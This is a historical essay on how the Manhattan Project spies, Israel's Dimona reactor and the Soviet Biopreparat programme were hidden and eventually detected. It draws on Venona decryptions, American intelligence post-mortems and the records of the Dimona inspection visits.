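George Koval was a trained Soviet agent. He was born in Iowa, moved to the Soviet Union with his communist parents in 1932, and studied chemistry in Moscow. The GRU sent him back to the United States in 1940. The US Army drafted him, noticed his scientific training, and in 1944 assigned him to Oak Ridge to monitor radiation, a job that took him through many of the buildings. In 1945 he moved to a plant in Dayton, Ohio, that prepared polonium for the bomb's initiator. Russian officials later said his reports had helped Soviet scientists make their own initiator. He returned to the Soviet Union in 1948, before the FBI suspected him. His story became widely known in 2007,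 when Russia gave him a posthumous award.

### Why vetting failed

Most of these men had communist histories, and several had hardly hidden them. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy gave reasons why they were cleared anyway. The Army ran security itself, and the FBI had no responsibility for investigating project staff until 1947. The Soviet Union was an ally, so investigators spent much of their effort looking for German, Italian and Japanese agents. The project also had to hire tens of thousands of people quickly. The committee thought the biggest factor was probably the urgency of a war effort shared among three countries.

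Fuchs got in through the alliance with Britain. The British government certified in writing that he was trustworthy, and the U.S. Army did not ask how it had reached that conclusion, because Britain was a sovereign country. British officials had known since 1941 that the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, had listed Fuchs as a communist, but they could not check this. Allan Nunn May, a British physicist in Montreal who gave a Soviet officer samples of enriched uranium, got access through the same kind of assurance.

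British assurances had nothing to do with Greenglass, Hall or Seborer, who were all American. The absence of the FBI is also a weak explanation, because investigators did no better with Seborer after the war. In August 1949 his commanding officer at a Navy laboratory recommended his removal as a security risk, but a review board overturned the recommendation three weeks later. The reviewers found his communist connections but no sign that he had spied. Many young American scientists and engineers held left-wing views at the time, and most of them never passed on any secrets.

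The committee argued more convincingly that Army security officers had too little time to examine the few hundred people who knew enough to help another country build a bomb, because they were trying to stop every employee from revealing anything to Germany or Japan, even that the project existed. Soviet officers concentrated on this smaller group and mostly ignored ordinary employees. Fuchs was harder to detect because he was known for following security rules scrupulously.

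The need for secrecy also protected at least one suspected spy after security officers had found him. In 1944 the FBI secretly searched the New York apartment of Arthur Adams, a GRU officer, and found notes on experiments at Oak Ridge. Agents had also seen him meet Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the project. According to the MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* (2023), officials arrested neither man because they feared that a trial would publicize the bomb before its first use, that arrests would upset relations with an ally, and that courts might reject evidence from searches without warrants. Adams eventually slipped out of the country.

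### What compartmentalization could and could not stop

Compartmentalization limited what some of the spies could learn. A Soviet official once asked Greenglass for a mathematical formula describing the explosive lenses, and he could not supply it. When Gold later offered to visit Greenglass again on a trip west to see Fuchs, Gold's Soviet superior told him not to bother. Seborer's access seems to have been similarly limited.

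The limits were looser in practice than on paper. A curious technician could learn a good deal from colleagues, and Greenglass learned far more than his job required. Los Alamos also allowed staff to leave safes open during the day if an authorized person was watching them.

Compartmentalization restricted Fuchs much less, because Los Alamos exempted its scientific staff from the strictest limits. Implosion involved physics, explosives, metallurgy and electronics, so the people working on it had to talk to each other. Fuchs attended technical meetings that brought several divisions together, and Carr concludes that Fuchs knew at least something about the work of every major part of the laboratory. He had also worked on uranium enrichment in New York, which made him one of very few senior researchers who understood both how to make bomb material and how to use it.

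The Army could not have kept Fuchs out of those meetings without losing his help with the bomb. Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division, called him one of its most valuable men. Compartmentalization can reduce the number of people who know enough to give away a whole project, but some people need that knowledge to put the parts together.

### What the Army believed

The Army thought its counterintelligence had succeeded. The official history that counted more than 1,500 leaks also describes agents who posed as hotel clerks, electricians and gamblers to watch suspects. It concludes that quick investigation had "prevented the passing of any substantial amount of Project information". *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes this passage from a newly declassified page.

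Aftergood dates the history containing that verdict to 1944, when Hall had only just made contact and American officials had no idea that Fuchs was a spy. *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says*, a *New York Times* report reposted by Batvinis (2014), dates the Army's security report to December 1945. If the later date is right, the claim is harder to excuse, because Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had by then defected with papers that exposed Nunn May.

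Political leaders were just as confident that the secret was safe. On 24 July 1945, at the Potsdam conference, President Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new bomb of unusual power. Stalin said he was glad to hear it and asked no questions. James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, concluded that Stalin had not understood how important the bomb was. Fuchs had told Moscow in June that a test was planned.

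### How Venona worked

Most of what Americans later learned about the spies began with enciphered telegrams that Soviet offices in the United States sent to Moscow. The US government kept copies, and on 1 February 1943 Army codebreakers at Arlington Hall, in Virginia, started trying to read them in a program later called Venona.

Soviet clerks enciphered messages in two steps. They used a codebook to turn words and phrases into numbers, then added random digits from a one-time pad, a set of pages that only the sender and receiver had. The cipher is unbreakable if clerks use each page only once, but the Soviet Union had issued some pages twice, probably because of the pressure of the German advance on Moscow (Hatch, 2022, *Venona*).

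An invented example shows why this mattered. Suppose one clerk adds the random digits 8562 to the code number 3174, digit by digit and without carrying, and gets 1636. Another clerk adds the same digits to 5091 and gets 3553. An analyst who subtracts the second result from the first, digit by digit and without borrowing, gets 8183. The random digits cancel out, so this is also the difference between the two original code numbers.

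The analysts still had to find the matching pages among thousands of telegrams, then use the statistics of common code numbers to separate the two messages. They then had to work out what each code number meant. Meredith Gardner, a linguist, reconstructed the codebook used in 1944 and 1945 from context, without seeing a copy.

Decrypting the messages and identifying the spies took years. The analysts made their first break into the KGB's cipher in November 1944, but Gardner first read parts of the messages in 1946. On 20 December 1946 he read part of a two-year-old telegram listing leading scientists on the Manhattan Project. The spies appeared under cover names, so the FBI had to match fragmentary biographical details to real people. It did not start working regularly with Gardner until October 1948. By the summer of 1949 investigators had established that two cover names, REST and CHARLES,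 both belonged to Fuchs.

Coverage was also patchy. *The Venona Story*, a history by the NSA, the US codebreaking agency, reports that analysts could read 49 percent of the KGB's 1944 messages from New York to Moscow, but only 15 percent of those from 1943 and 1.8 percent from 1942. Of the first 49 translations about atomic spying that the agency released, only one was a GRU message. This may help explain why Koval, who worked for the GRU, escaped notice for so long.

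One identification could lead to several more. Fuchs identified Gold from a photograph on 22 May 1950, according to the Nuclear Museum. Gold led the FBI to Greenglass, who implicated the Rosenbergs. The identifications stopped there because Soviet officers kept their best sources apart, and neither Fuchs nor Greenglass could have named Hall.

The Soviet Union knew about Venona long before the United States made it public in July 1995, fifteen years after the program ended. William Weisband, a linguist at Arlington Hall, was a KGB agent, and Kim Philby, a Soviet spy in British intelligence, regularly received summaries of the translations. Moscow could not take back the telegrams it had already sent, but it could warn the people mentioned in them.

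### Why Seborer stayed unknown until 2019

Seborer left the United States by ship in July 1951 with his brother Stuart, Stuart's wife and her mother. They toured Europe and Israel for about a year, then disappeared into East Germany. The brothers had lost jobs or clearances because of their communist ties, but the FBI did not suspect them of spying.

The FBI got its first hint in November 1954 from Jack Childs, a communist official who was secretly its informant. Childs had gone to Toronto with Needleman to meet Canadian communists who had just been in Moscow, and he heard Needleman spell out the name Seborer. Over the next year Needleman told Childs that Oscar had been "in New Mexico" and refused to draw him a diagram. By late 1955 the FBI was convinced that it had found another atomic spy.

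The FBI could do little about him because he was out of reach in East Germany, and questioning his relatives might have led Needleman to suspect Childs. Childs and his brother Morris were the FBI's best sources on the American Communist Party and its dealings with Moscow, and they kept reporting until 1980. The bureau limited its inquiries and used a worried relative's letter as a pretext for asking about the family.

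After that the evidence sat in separate archives. Notes from KGB files, published in 2009, mention a Los Alamos source with the cover name Godsend and his two brothers, who were in the same group, but do not give his real name. The FBI released the relevant files in 2011, but the few dozen pages on Seborer's spying were scattered among tens of thousands. Klehr and Haynes connected the two sets of records. Godsend had been at Los Alamos, was one of three brothers, and had an American handler connected with Amtorg, all of which fit Seborer. In 1947 Moscow had asked its officers to see whether Godsend could return to Los Alamos, and Seborer applied for a civilian job there that May.

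A false lead had confused the search for a fourth spy. In the early 1990s, former KGB officers wrote about a Los Alamos source called Perseus, and in 2009 the Los Alamos National Laboratory website still listed him as a possible spy. Klehr and Haynes argue that Russian intelligence invented Perseus to protect Hall, who was still alive and had not been exposed. Seborer died in Moscow in April 2015, four years before they published.

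### How much time the spies saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, sooner than American analysts had expected. The bomb closely copied the American plutonium weapon, so espionage clearly affected its design, but it is harder to say how much espionage affected the date of the test.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated in 1951 that Fuchs, Nunn May, Greenglass and Bruno Pontecorvo had saved the Soviet program at least 18 months. Pontecorvo was an Italian-born physicist who worked on reactors in Canada and fled to the Soviet Union in 1950. The committee reasoned that the Americans had spent years on false leads. They had built three kinds of plant for making uranium-235 before finding that gaseous diffusion was by far the best, and Soviet scientists could learn this from Fuchs.

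Fuchs told a British official that he had saved the Soviet Union at least a year. William Laurence, a science reporter who had visited Los Alamos during the war, estimated that he had saved it three to ten years. Yuli Khariton, a senior Soviet weapon scientist, said after the Cold War that the whole Soviet people should be grateful to Fuchs for the vast amount of information he had provided.

One reason to doubt that espionage saved the Soviet Union much time is that the country had almost no uranium mining when its project began, and it needed a great deal of uranium for a reactor that could make plutonium. Stolen drawings could help with some of the engineering, but the Soviets still had to obtain the uranium and build both the reactor and a reprocessing plant.

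A country can test a bomb only when it has both the material and a working design, so whichever comes later sets the date. Suppose Soviet plutonium was always going to be ready in mid-1949. If Soviet physicists would have needed until early 1951 to design an implosion bomb alone, the spies saved about a year and a half. If they would have finished in 1948, the stolen design saved them a lot of work but did not make the test any earlier. Fuchs made the same point when he said his reports had let the Soviet scientists start on the explosive part early and have it ready when the plutonium was.

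The committee's figure looks weak by this test. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so information about uranium enrichment could not have brought it forward. Fuchs said he had given nothing that would speed up plutonium production, although he did pass on what he learned about it near the end of his time at Los Alamos. Nunn May and Pontecorvo knew more about reactors, but the committee had no proof that Pontecorvo had spied before he fled. It also had no Soviet records.

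Historians who used Soviet archives after the Cold War found that Beria did not fully trust his spies or his scientists, so he used the stolen material mainly to check the scientists' results. Most people on the project did not know about this material, and they often repeated work it already covered. This would have reduced the time that spying saved, but the few leaders who knew which design had worked could still steer everyone else away from dead ends.

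Spying could plausibly have saved the Soviet Union one to two years if its physicists would otherwise have struggled with implosion, the hardest design problem at Los Alamos. Laurence's longer estimates are much harder to believe, because they imply that without the spies, the Soviet Union would have had plutonium for years but been unable to make a bomb from it. The spies probably did more to reduce the risk of failure than to speed up construction.

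### When Moscow knew

Moscow's first signal came in 1941, when Beria received reports that Britain and the United States were doing atomic research. This was before the Army took over the American work in 1942 and before any plants were built.

Recognition is harder to date, because Beria's doubts seem to have outlasted the decision to look into a Soviet bomb. In October 1944 Boris Merkulov, the head of Soviet state security, reminded him that important information on the start of the American work had arrived in 1942 and 1943 (*Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria*, 1944). In February 1943 the Soviet government set up a laboratory for its own bomb under the physicist Igor Kurchatov. A reasonable estimate for recognition is between early 1942 and the end of 1943.

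Soviet intelligence therefore detected the project at most about a year and a half after the Army took it over, and possibly almost immediately. American counterintelligence took much longer to detect the spying. Fuchs arrived in New York in late 1943, and nobody identified him as a Soviet agent until the summer of 1949.

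## How Dimona was seen, misread and inspected

In 1955 Israel had no reactor, no heavy water and very little uranium, so it had to buy most of the Dimona project abroad, and people in France, Norway and Britain knew parts of the secret from early on. Dimona was also much smaller than the Manhattan Project. American officials guessed in December 1960 that it would cost between $40 million and $200 million, at most a tenth of the Manhattan Project's cost.

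### How Israel assembled the project

Ben-Gurion gave the job to Shimon Peres, the 32-year-old director general of the Defense Ministry. David Bergmann, who chaired the Israeli Atomic Energy Commission, wanted Israel to develop nuclear technology itself. Peres preferred to get as much of a weapons program as possible from a foreign supplier, and he kept Bergmann's commission almost entirely out of the arrangements, according to Cohen and Burr.

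Israel first approached the United States. In July 1956 Bergmann formally asked for help with a 10-megawatt reactor using natural uranium and heavy water. The US Atomic Energy Commission replied that a reactor capable of making plutonium would need a new agreement with stricter safeguards, and Israel dropped the request.

France was more willing. The French and Israeli atomic energy commissions agreed in principle on a small research reactor in September 1956, weeks before Israel, France and Britain attacked Egypt in the Suez crisis. The Soviet Union threatened all three with nuclear weapons. The experience strengthened France's decision to build a bomb, and France agreed to help Israel build one too. In October 1957 Peres signed an agreement for a much larger reactor, comparable to the G-1 reactor that made plutonium at Marcoule in southern France.

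Israel made a separate deal with the French company Saint-Gobain for the underground plant that would extract the plutonium, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel, the United States, and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65* (2020), which reproduces a study by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. President Charles de Gaulle ended the French government's part in Dimona in 1960, but Saint-Gobain kept working on the plant. Because the contract was separate, a French official could know about the reactor agreement without knowing about the plant.

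Israel's heavy water came from Norway by way of Britain. Gunnar Randers, who directed the Norwegian Institute for Atomic Energy, knew that Israel wanted it for a 40-megawatt "production reactor". Noratom, a Norwegian company, had sold Britain more heavy water than it turned out to need. Noratom bought back 20 tons and shipped it directly from Britain to Israel, so it didn't have to apply for a Norwegian export license. The Norwegian Foreign Ministry insisted on a promise of peaceful use and a right of inspection, and Israel accepted both in February 1959. Some British officials wanted to tell the United States about the sale, but the British government never did.

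In 1957 Israel went back to the United States for a reactor it could acknowledge openly. American Machine and Foundry (AMF) built a one-megawatt research reactor at Soreq, near Tel Aviv, under Atoms for Peace, the American program for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Construction began in January 1958, at about the same time as at Dimona. Cohen and Burr describe Soreq as camouflage for the larger project. It worked well because any American who heard that Israel was building a reactor could assume the rumor was about Soreq.

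### What American files held before July 1960

On 8 December 1960, American analysts concluded that Dimona was at least partly for weapons. On 13 December, the US Intelligence Board asked why it had taken them so long. The Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, a group of nuclear specialists from several agencies, drafted a post-mortem by the end of January. The committee found that some offices had held revealing information since April 1958, according to the National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed*.

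The first lead began in March 1958, when the State Department noticed a report in the *Jerusalem Post* that France was supplying Israel with uranium, and told its embassy in Tel Aviv to find out about all Israeli nuclear work. On 15 April an embassy officer went to see Bergmann, who said that the French minister quoted in the article "did not know what he was talking about" and described the cooperation as little more than exchanging reports and sending students. But he also mentioned a plan to build an experimental reactor within about two and a half years.

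American analysts assumed Bergmann meant Soreq. The State Department also filed the embassy's report under research and development instead of nuclear energy, where someone tracing the Israeli program would have looked. Bergmann may have been careless, since Israeli colleagues thought he was bad at keeping secrets, or he may have been trying to confuse his visitor.

A better lead came from Oslo in June 1959, when the Norwegian Foreign Ministry told an official of the US Atomic Energy Commission about the heavy water sale, though not how much Israel was buying. The American embassy sent a record of the conversation to Washington, where it stayed with mid-level officials at the State Department and the commission until December 1960. The CIA had learned of the sale separately earlier that year. Nobody who read the record asked the Norwegians about the quantity. They should have, because the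 Soreq reactor used ordinary water, so a large purchase of heavy water would have implied a second reactor.

In mid-1959 an intelligence source reported on the site in the Negev. Analysts discounted the report because other claims in it were demonstrably untrue. Their distrust of the source was reasonable, but military attachés could have checked for a large building site themselves, as they did a year later.

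The committee concluded that Washington could have seen through the secrecy at least a year earlier if it had read this evidence properly. Cohen and Burr argue that early American pressure on France and Norway might then have ended the project. Their argument is plausible because in 1958 Israel still depended on both countries for parts it could not make, but it holds only if Washington would have acted more firmly than it did in 1960.

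The post-mortem does not mention the U-2, the high-altitude American spy plane. Dino Brugioni, who worked at the CIA's photographic center, said decades later that U-2 photographs taken in 1958 had shown the excavation and that analysts had marked it as a probable nuclear site. By his account, the center's director showed the pictures to President Eisenhower and to Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, and neither man reacted. The two photographic analysts were left thinking that Eisenhower wanted Israel to have the bomb.

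No declassified record has confirmed this story. Its absence from the post-mortem doesn't disprove it, because the committee classified that document only as secret and was deliberately vague about its sources. If Brugioni was right, the president had seen Dimona more than two years before his analysts formally recognized it.

The project was also no great secret in Beersheba, the nearest city. French technicians had moved into a block of modern buildings there and opened a school for their children. Bus drivers would stop at a restaurant to ask the way to the reactor, according to the JTA's *Construction Work on Israel's New Atomic Reactor Is Kept No Secret*, a news agency report from after the discovery. The agency's Israeli sources had an interest in claiming that their government had hidden nothing. But the French school would have been hard to invent, and an American spending a few days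 in Beersheba could probably have learned about the reactor.

### Five months of discovery

The American businessman who told the embassy about Dimona in July 1960 worked for AMF, which had built the Soreq reactor, so he was unlikely to confuse the two. He had heard from the oil executive that French engineers had spent two years building a gas-cooled power reactor of about 60 megawatts near Beersheba and would need two more years to finish it.

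The embassy reported the conversation on 2 August. The report took a few weeks to reach nuclear experts at the CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission, who then began to find the older leads in their files. The CIA drew up a list of technical questions, including whether Israel was building a reprocessing plant. The State Department sent the questions out on 19 October, almost three months after the tip, and marked them routine.

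In Paris, an American representative raised the matter with a member of the French Atomic Energy Commission, who flatly denied that the commission was helping Israel build a power reactor. The denial was literally true, because Dimona was not a power reactor. The official may have intended to mislead or may not have known about Dimona, since few people at the commission had heard of the project.

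Israeli officials gave inconsistent accounts of Dimona. Addy Cohen, the Finance Ministry official who called it a textile plant during a helicopter flight with the American ambassador, said in 2015 that he had made up the answer on the spot. But in December 1960 he had told American diplomats "that was our story at the time", and dated one such flight to February. If the February date is right, Americans had noticed the site and asked about it five months before the AMF tip. Other Israeli officials called it a metallurgical laboratory, a weather station or part of a new university. One told an American aid official that it was a military installation and suggested asking the military attaché.

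Henry Gomberg, a professor of nuclear engineering at the University of Michigan, provided the most useful human report. He visited Israel in November 1960 as a guest of Bergmann's commission, to advise on nuclear education. He noticed that Israel was training far more nuclear specialists than its declared program needed. At the Weizmann Institute, someone mentioned plans to work with gram quantities of plutonium, which dismayed his guide. Gomberg concluded that a site his hosts had called an agricultural experiment station was a large secret reactor able to make plutonium for weapons. He told an American official in Paris on his way home and gave a full account in Washington on 1 December.

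By then the attachés had photographed the site, but experts could not tell from the pictures what kind of reactor it was. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Israeli Reactor Site* (1960) describes two construction areas about 1,500 feet apart, one with a large dome and the other with a tall cylinder. If the cylinder was an exhaust stack, Israel was probably building an air-cooled plutonium reactor like the French G-1. If it was a water tank, the reactor was under the dome and could be any of several types. Estimates of the reactor's power ranged from 15 to 300 megawatts, with 100 the most likely. Israel later gave the figure as 24 and then 26.

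The analysts judged the site's purpose from other clues. The power lines into it looked too heavy for a small research reactor, and they saw no reason for the secrecy if the work was innocent. The formal estimate of 8 December also treated the secrecy and the remote location as clues to the purpose. The History News Network's *Elements of 1960 CIA Report Hold True Today* quotes the estimate's prediction that Israel would stress the peaceful nature of the reactor in any announcement. Ben-Gurion did so in the Knesset, Israel's parliament, on 21 December.

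### The plant that one committee got right

The reactor was then public knowledge, but the reprocessing plant was not. The Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee was the only committee that had correctly reported the plant. Its report, which Burr and Cohen published, was dated 2 December 1960, six days before the formal estimate.

The committee gave no reasons, so it may have had a good source or may have inferred the plant from the reactor. The question came up at the White House on 19 December, when the secretary of defense said Dimona was not for peaceful uses. Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, thought this was in some doubt because it was unclear whether the site had a separation plant. John McCone, who had succeeded Strauss at the Atomic Energy Commission, answered that his staff believed there was one, and that it would make no sense for Israel to do only part of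 the job.

American estimates then dropped the correct answer. From 1961 until at least 1967, they treated the plant as something Israel had not yet decided to build. Analysts thought construction would take about two years after such a decision, and they were fairly confident that they would notice. But the plant had been part of the plan from the start, so there was no new decision to detect.

*How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025) calls the disappearance a mystery, unless officials restricted the first report so tightly that later analysts never saw it. The American visits to Dimona probably contributed too, because analysts would have given little weight to an unexplained inference from 1960 after scientists had walked around the site and found no such plant. The CIA's timing was good even though its picture of the site was wrong. *'U.S. knew about nuke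 plans'* (Cohen) reports that in 1961 the agency expected Israel to be able to make enough plutonium for at least one bomb by 1965 or 1966.

### How the visits came about

American scientists visited Dimona eight times between 1961 and 1969 by Cohen and Burr's count, or nine times according to the 2020 study. The two governments negotiated these visits, which were by invitation, and the IAEA had no part in them. Ben-Gurion refused international safeguards until all countries accepted the same treatment, and Israeli officials later said that Egypt would obtain anything the agency's inspectors learned.

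The first two visitors came in May 1961, while the reactor was still under construction. Emanuel Pratt, the director of Dimona, told them that Israel was preparing for nuclear power and wanted experience building a nuclear facility. They went home satisfied that nobody had concealed anything, according to the diplomatic record in the Jewish Virtual Library's *John F. Kennedy Administration*. According to the Wilson Center, their report allowed President Kennedy to meet Ben-Gurion that month. After a second visit in 1962, Washington told other governments that Dimona was for peaceful purposes only.

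These early visits did not convince Kennedy. In the spring of 1963 he asked for two a year, which led to an angry exchange of letters with Ben-Gurion and then with Levi Eshkol, who succeeded Ben-Gurion as prime minister that June. In August Eshkol agreed to "periodic visits". The frequency mattered because weapons plutonium is best made by removing the fuel early, before too many unwanted plutonium isotopes build up. A team that came once a year could miss a whole cycle of loading, irradiation and removal.

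Israel never accepted the twice-yearly schedule. The next visit took place in January 1964, after Kennedy's death, and that October Eshkol asked President Johnson to postpone the following one until after Israeli elections in November 1965. He said a leak would hurt him politically. American officials thought the excuse flimsy. They calculated that with two years between visits, the reactor could produce 6 to 12 kilograms of plutonium, enough for up to two test devices. Eshkol gave way and set a date in January 1965, but he allowed one day at the site instead of the two that Washington wanted.

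### What the visitors saw

The 1965 visit shows how much a host can control an inspection without openly obstructing it. Brown (1965), an Atomic Energy Commission official, sent the team's detailed account to a congressional committee. The three visitors asked to start on Friday afternoon. Their hosts said too many people would still be at work and would have to learn the purpose of the visit, so the team went on Saturday, the Sabbath. An Israeli official took their cameras at the gate.

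The team added two plants that handled uranium to the printed schedule, which had left them out, and cut lunch from an hour and a half to half an hour. Israeli scientists had prepared long talks about their research, which the team had to interrupt, sometimes rudely. When the team asked about uranium that Israel had bought abroad, the hosts said this was outside the scope of the visit. The team left after about ten and a half hours without seeing every building, and noted that no American team had yet examined the workshops.

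The inspectors nevertheless considered the visit a satisfactory basis for judgment. They found no separation plant and no near-term possibility of a weapons program. Pratt seemed bitter about his budget and said he might have to shut the reactor down. A White House aide found the result reassuring but "all too pat", according to a 6 February note in the National Security Archive (1965), and suggested that Israel might be planning to make weapons elsewhere. Other officials wondered whether Israel had moved its weapons work to France.

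The next team, in the spring of 1966, tried to account for all the uranium at Dimona. According to records, the site had received 40.96 tonnes. The team checked documents, counted some of the fuel and looked for the blue glow that radioactive fuel gives off underwater. They accounted for 40.98 tonnes, including more than a tonne recorded as losses, and concluded that nobody had diverted any uranium.

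This result was less reassuring than it looked, because the accounts covered only uranium that Israel had declared. American officials knew that Israel had bought another 80 to 100 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Argentina, but the new director of Dimona said he had never heard of the purchase. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Preliminary Report of the Visit to Atomic Energy Sites in Israel* (1966) pointed out that Israel could run this other uranium through the reactor between visits, then put the recorded fuel back for the next team to count.

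The reactor could have made far more plutonium than its records indicated. They showed 739 megawatt-days of operation in the year to March 1966, about 8 percent of its capacity. At roughly one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, that is about 0.7 kilograms, while a full year at 26 megawatts would have produced about 9.5. The visitors allowed for a "bare possibility" that the reactor had secretly made about 3 kilograms. They wrote that Israel might have deceived them, but thought it unlikely, and they advised American intelligence to watch the whole country for a hidden plant.

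The plant was underground at Dimona itself. It was finished around 1965 and began producing plutonium in 1966. Cohen and Burr write that staff spent weeks before each visit hiding the plant and altering other parts of the site to fit the research cover story. They also report that Israel was reprocessing the reactor's fuel every six months. Eshkol told colleagues he was afraid the Americans would find the plant and expose him as a liar.

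### The warning of 1967

In February 1967 several Israelis told the American embassy that their country had completed, or was about to complete, a separation plant at Dimona, that the reactor had been running at full capacity, and that Israel could assemble a weapon in six to eight weeks. Some of the sources belonged to a group campaigning against Israeli nuclear weapons. The State Department's Near East bureau was inclined to treat the reports cautiously, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* (1967).

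In *Nuclear Developments*, a 9 March memo from the State Department's intelligence bureau, Hughes took the claims more seriously. He could neither prove nor disprove them, but he thought those about the plant were plausible. He doubted that Israel could have a weapon so soon, and reasoned that a separation plant as large as one report suggested would not have fitted inside the buildings inspectors had seen the year before. His argument was sound for those buildings but did not rule out a plant underneath them. He recommended getting more information from the sources and sending another inspection team at once.

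The team arrived on 20 April, and its findings are in the National Security Archive's *Preliminary Report of the Visit to Atomic Energy Sites in Israel* (1967). It asked to take smears, wiping surfaces to collect traces of radioactive material. This was probably its best chance of finding evidence of hidden reprocessing. The host refused, saying the original agreement ruled out sampling, instruments and photographs.

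The visitors also asked whether Saint-Gobain was designing a reprocessing plant for Israel. The director and the prime minister's representative said it was not. The question suggests somebody in Washington had heard the name of the right company, nineteen years before French officials confirmed its role. But the team accepted the denial and reported that no reprocessing plant existed or was under construction at Dimona. It warned that the used fuel in the storage pool and the fuel still in the reactor together held about 11 kilograms of plutonium, more than the IAEA's 8-kilogram threshold for a weapon. It also asked for an American to witness any shipment of fuel to France.

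About a month later, as war with Egypt approached, Israel assembled two or three nuclear devices at another site, with cores made from Dimona's plutonium. It planned to explode one as a demonstration if the country's existence was in danger. The 1967 sources were therefore roughly right about the plant and the timing. The plan became public only in 2017, when researchers published the testimony of a participant who had died.

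### Whether Washington wanted to know

Israel clearly deceived the inspectors, who gave the same reassuring conclusions in secret reports to their own government, where they had no reason to pretend. Washington also staked some of its credibility on those conclusions. Johnson spent months persuading Eshkol to let him tell President Nasser of Egypt that Dimona was peaceful, though no record has surfaced that he sent the message. In March 1965 the State Department assured the French foreign minister that Israel was not making weapons at Dimona, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* (1965). At the time, a French company was finishing the separation plant there.

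Many officials had doubts. Robert Webber, the science attaché in Tel Aviv, was convinced that Israel wanted weapons and hinted that it was hiding the evidence. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, told the embassy in January 1965 that he strongly believed a weapons effort had begun. The US government could have acted on these doubts, for instance by making aid depend on longer visits and the right to take samples. In late 1960 it considered using economic aid as pressure but apparently never did. At the time, officials wanted to avoid a public quarrel with a friendly country, and the Eisenhower administration had only weeks left in office.

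A few Americans suspected that information about Dimona had been deliberately withheld. John Hadden, the CIA's station chief in Tel Aviv from 1964 to 1968, believed that colleagues sympathetic to Israel had held it back. Like Brugioni's story about Eisenhower, this claim rests on later recollections. The documents better support a more ordinary explanation, that Kennedy and Johnson wanted to stop an Israeli bomb but accepted visits too restricted to find one because insisting on better terms would have meant a confrontation.

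In 1969 President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a secret understanding that the United States would accept Israel's nuclear status as long as Israel kept it undeclared. The visits ended that year. Since then, according to Cohen and Burr, no American president has acknowledged the Israeli bomb or pressed Israel to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Geronik (2018) argues that the policy suits both countries because it lets the United States support Israel's security without a formal defense pact and avoid the sanctions that, in his reading, American law requires against new nuclear powers.

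In October 1986, Mordechai Vanunu, who had worked at Dimona, gave the London *Sunday Times* the first public account from inside the complex. Francis Perrin, who had headed the French atomic energy commission when the deal was made, then confirmed that the complex had been a weapons project from the start, with an underground reprocessing plant. Israel has neither confirmed nor denied that it has nuclear weapons.

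### The detection dates

Work on the site started in early 1958. The first signal may have been Bergmann's remark about an experimental reactor that April, or U-2 photographs from around the same time, if they were as clear as Brugioni remembered. Recognition came on 8 December 1960, a detection lag of a little under three years from the start of construction. American officials had some evidence for almost all of that time.

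One U.S. committee recognized the separation plant on 2 December 1960, while it was still unfinished, but the rest of the government did not retain the knowledge. The Israeli sources gave a new indication of the plant in February 1967. Historians do not know when American intelligence accepted that it existed, and some of the evidence is still secret. The CIA has released a 1976 document on Dimona with its contents entirely blacked out, according to Ynet's *Declassified documents reveal when US learned Israel was inching toward nuclear bomb*.

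## How Biopreparat hid weapons work in a civilian drug industry, and how it came out

The Soviet Union gave Biopreparat a much stronger cover than Israel gave Dimona. Israel called Dimona a textile plant, but the first good photographs exposed that story because they showed a domed reactor. Biopreparat's institutes belonged to an official drug industry, some of them did legitimate work, and nearly all their equipment had both civilian and military uses.

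The Soviet biological weapons program began in 1928, long before Biopreparat existed. It became illegal in 1975, when the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, but continued for at least another seventeen years. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest and most sophisticated program of its kind.

### Why Moscow expanded the program

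On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States was giving up offensive biological weapons. Over the next few years the country destroyed its stocks and converted the plants. Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere, which the Soviet Union opposed until 1971. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that at the end of that year the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet program. When Soviet officials signed the treaty about four months later, their government already intended to break it.

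New science was one reason for the expansion. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes a program built around newly discovered biotechnologies, especially moving genes from one organism to another. Leitenberg says the people who kept the program going included a small group of senior scientists at the Soviet Academy of Sciences, a directorate of the General Staff, and the commission in charge of military industry. Soviet biology had done badly in the 1950s and 1960s, and military money probably gave the scientists a way to rebuild it.

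The risk of getting caught was also low. Britain's draft treaty would have banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions.

Soviet leaders also doubted that the United States had stopped. In PBS Frontline's interview *Dr. Christopher Davis*, the former British defence intelligence officer says that the American program was highly successful and that Nixon ended it at its peak. This may partly explain the Soviet doubt, since a government that would never have given up such a weapon voluntarily could easily have taken Nixon's announcement for a trick.

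American deception may have added to the doubt. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American research on chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to send messages claiming that a secret offensive program was continuing. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971. The messages stopped by the middle of that year, a few months before the Central Committee made its decision.

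Historians disagree about how much these messages mattered. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) suggests that American deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax (quoted in Bangor Daily News, *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, 2012). Two years later, Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. Both could be true, because the Soviet government might have decided to cheat for its own reasons and then made more anthrax because it thought the United States was doing the same.

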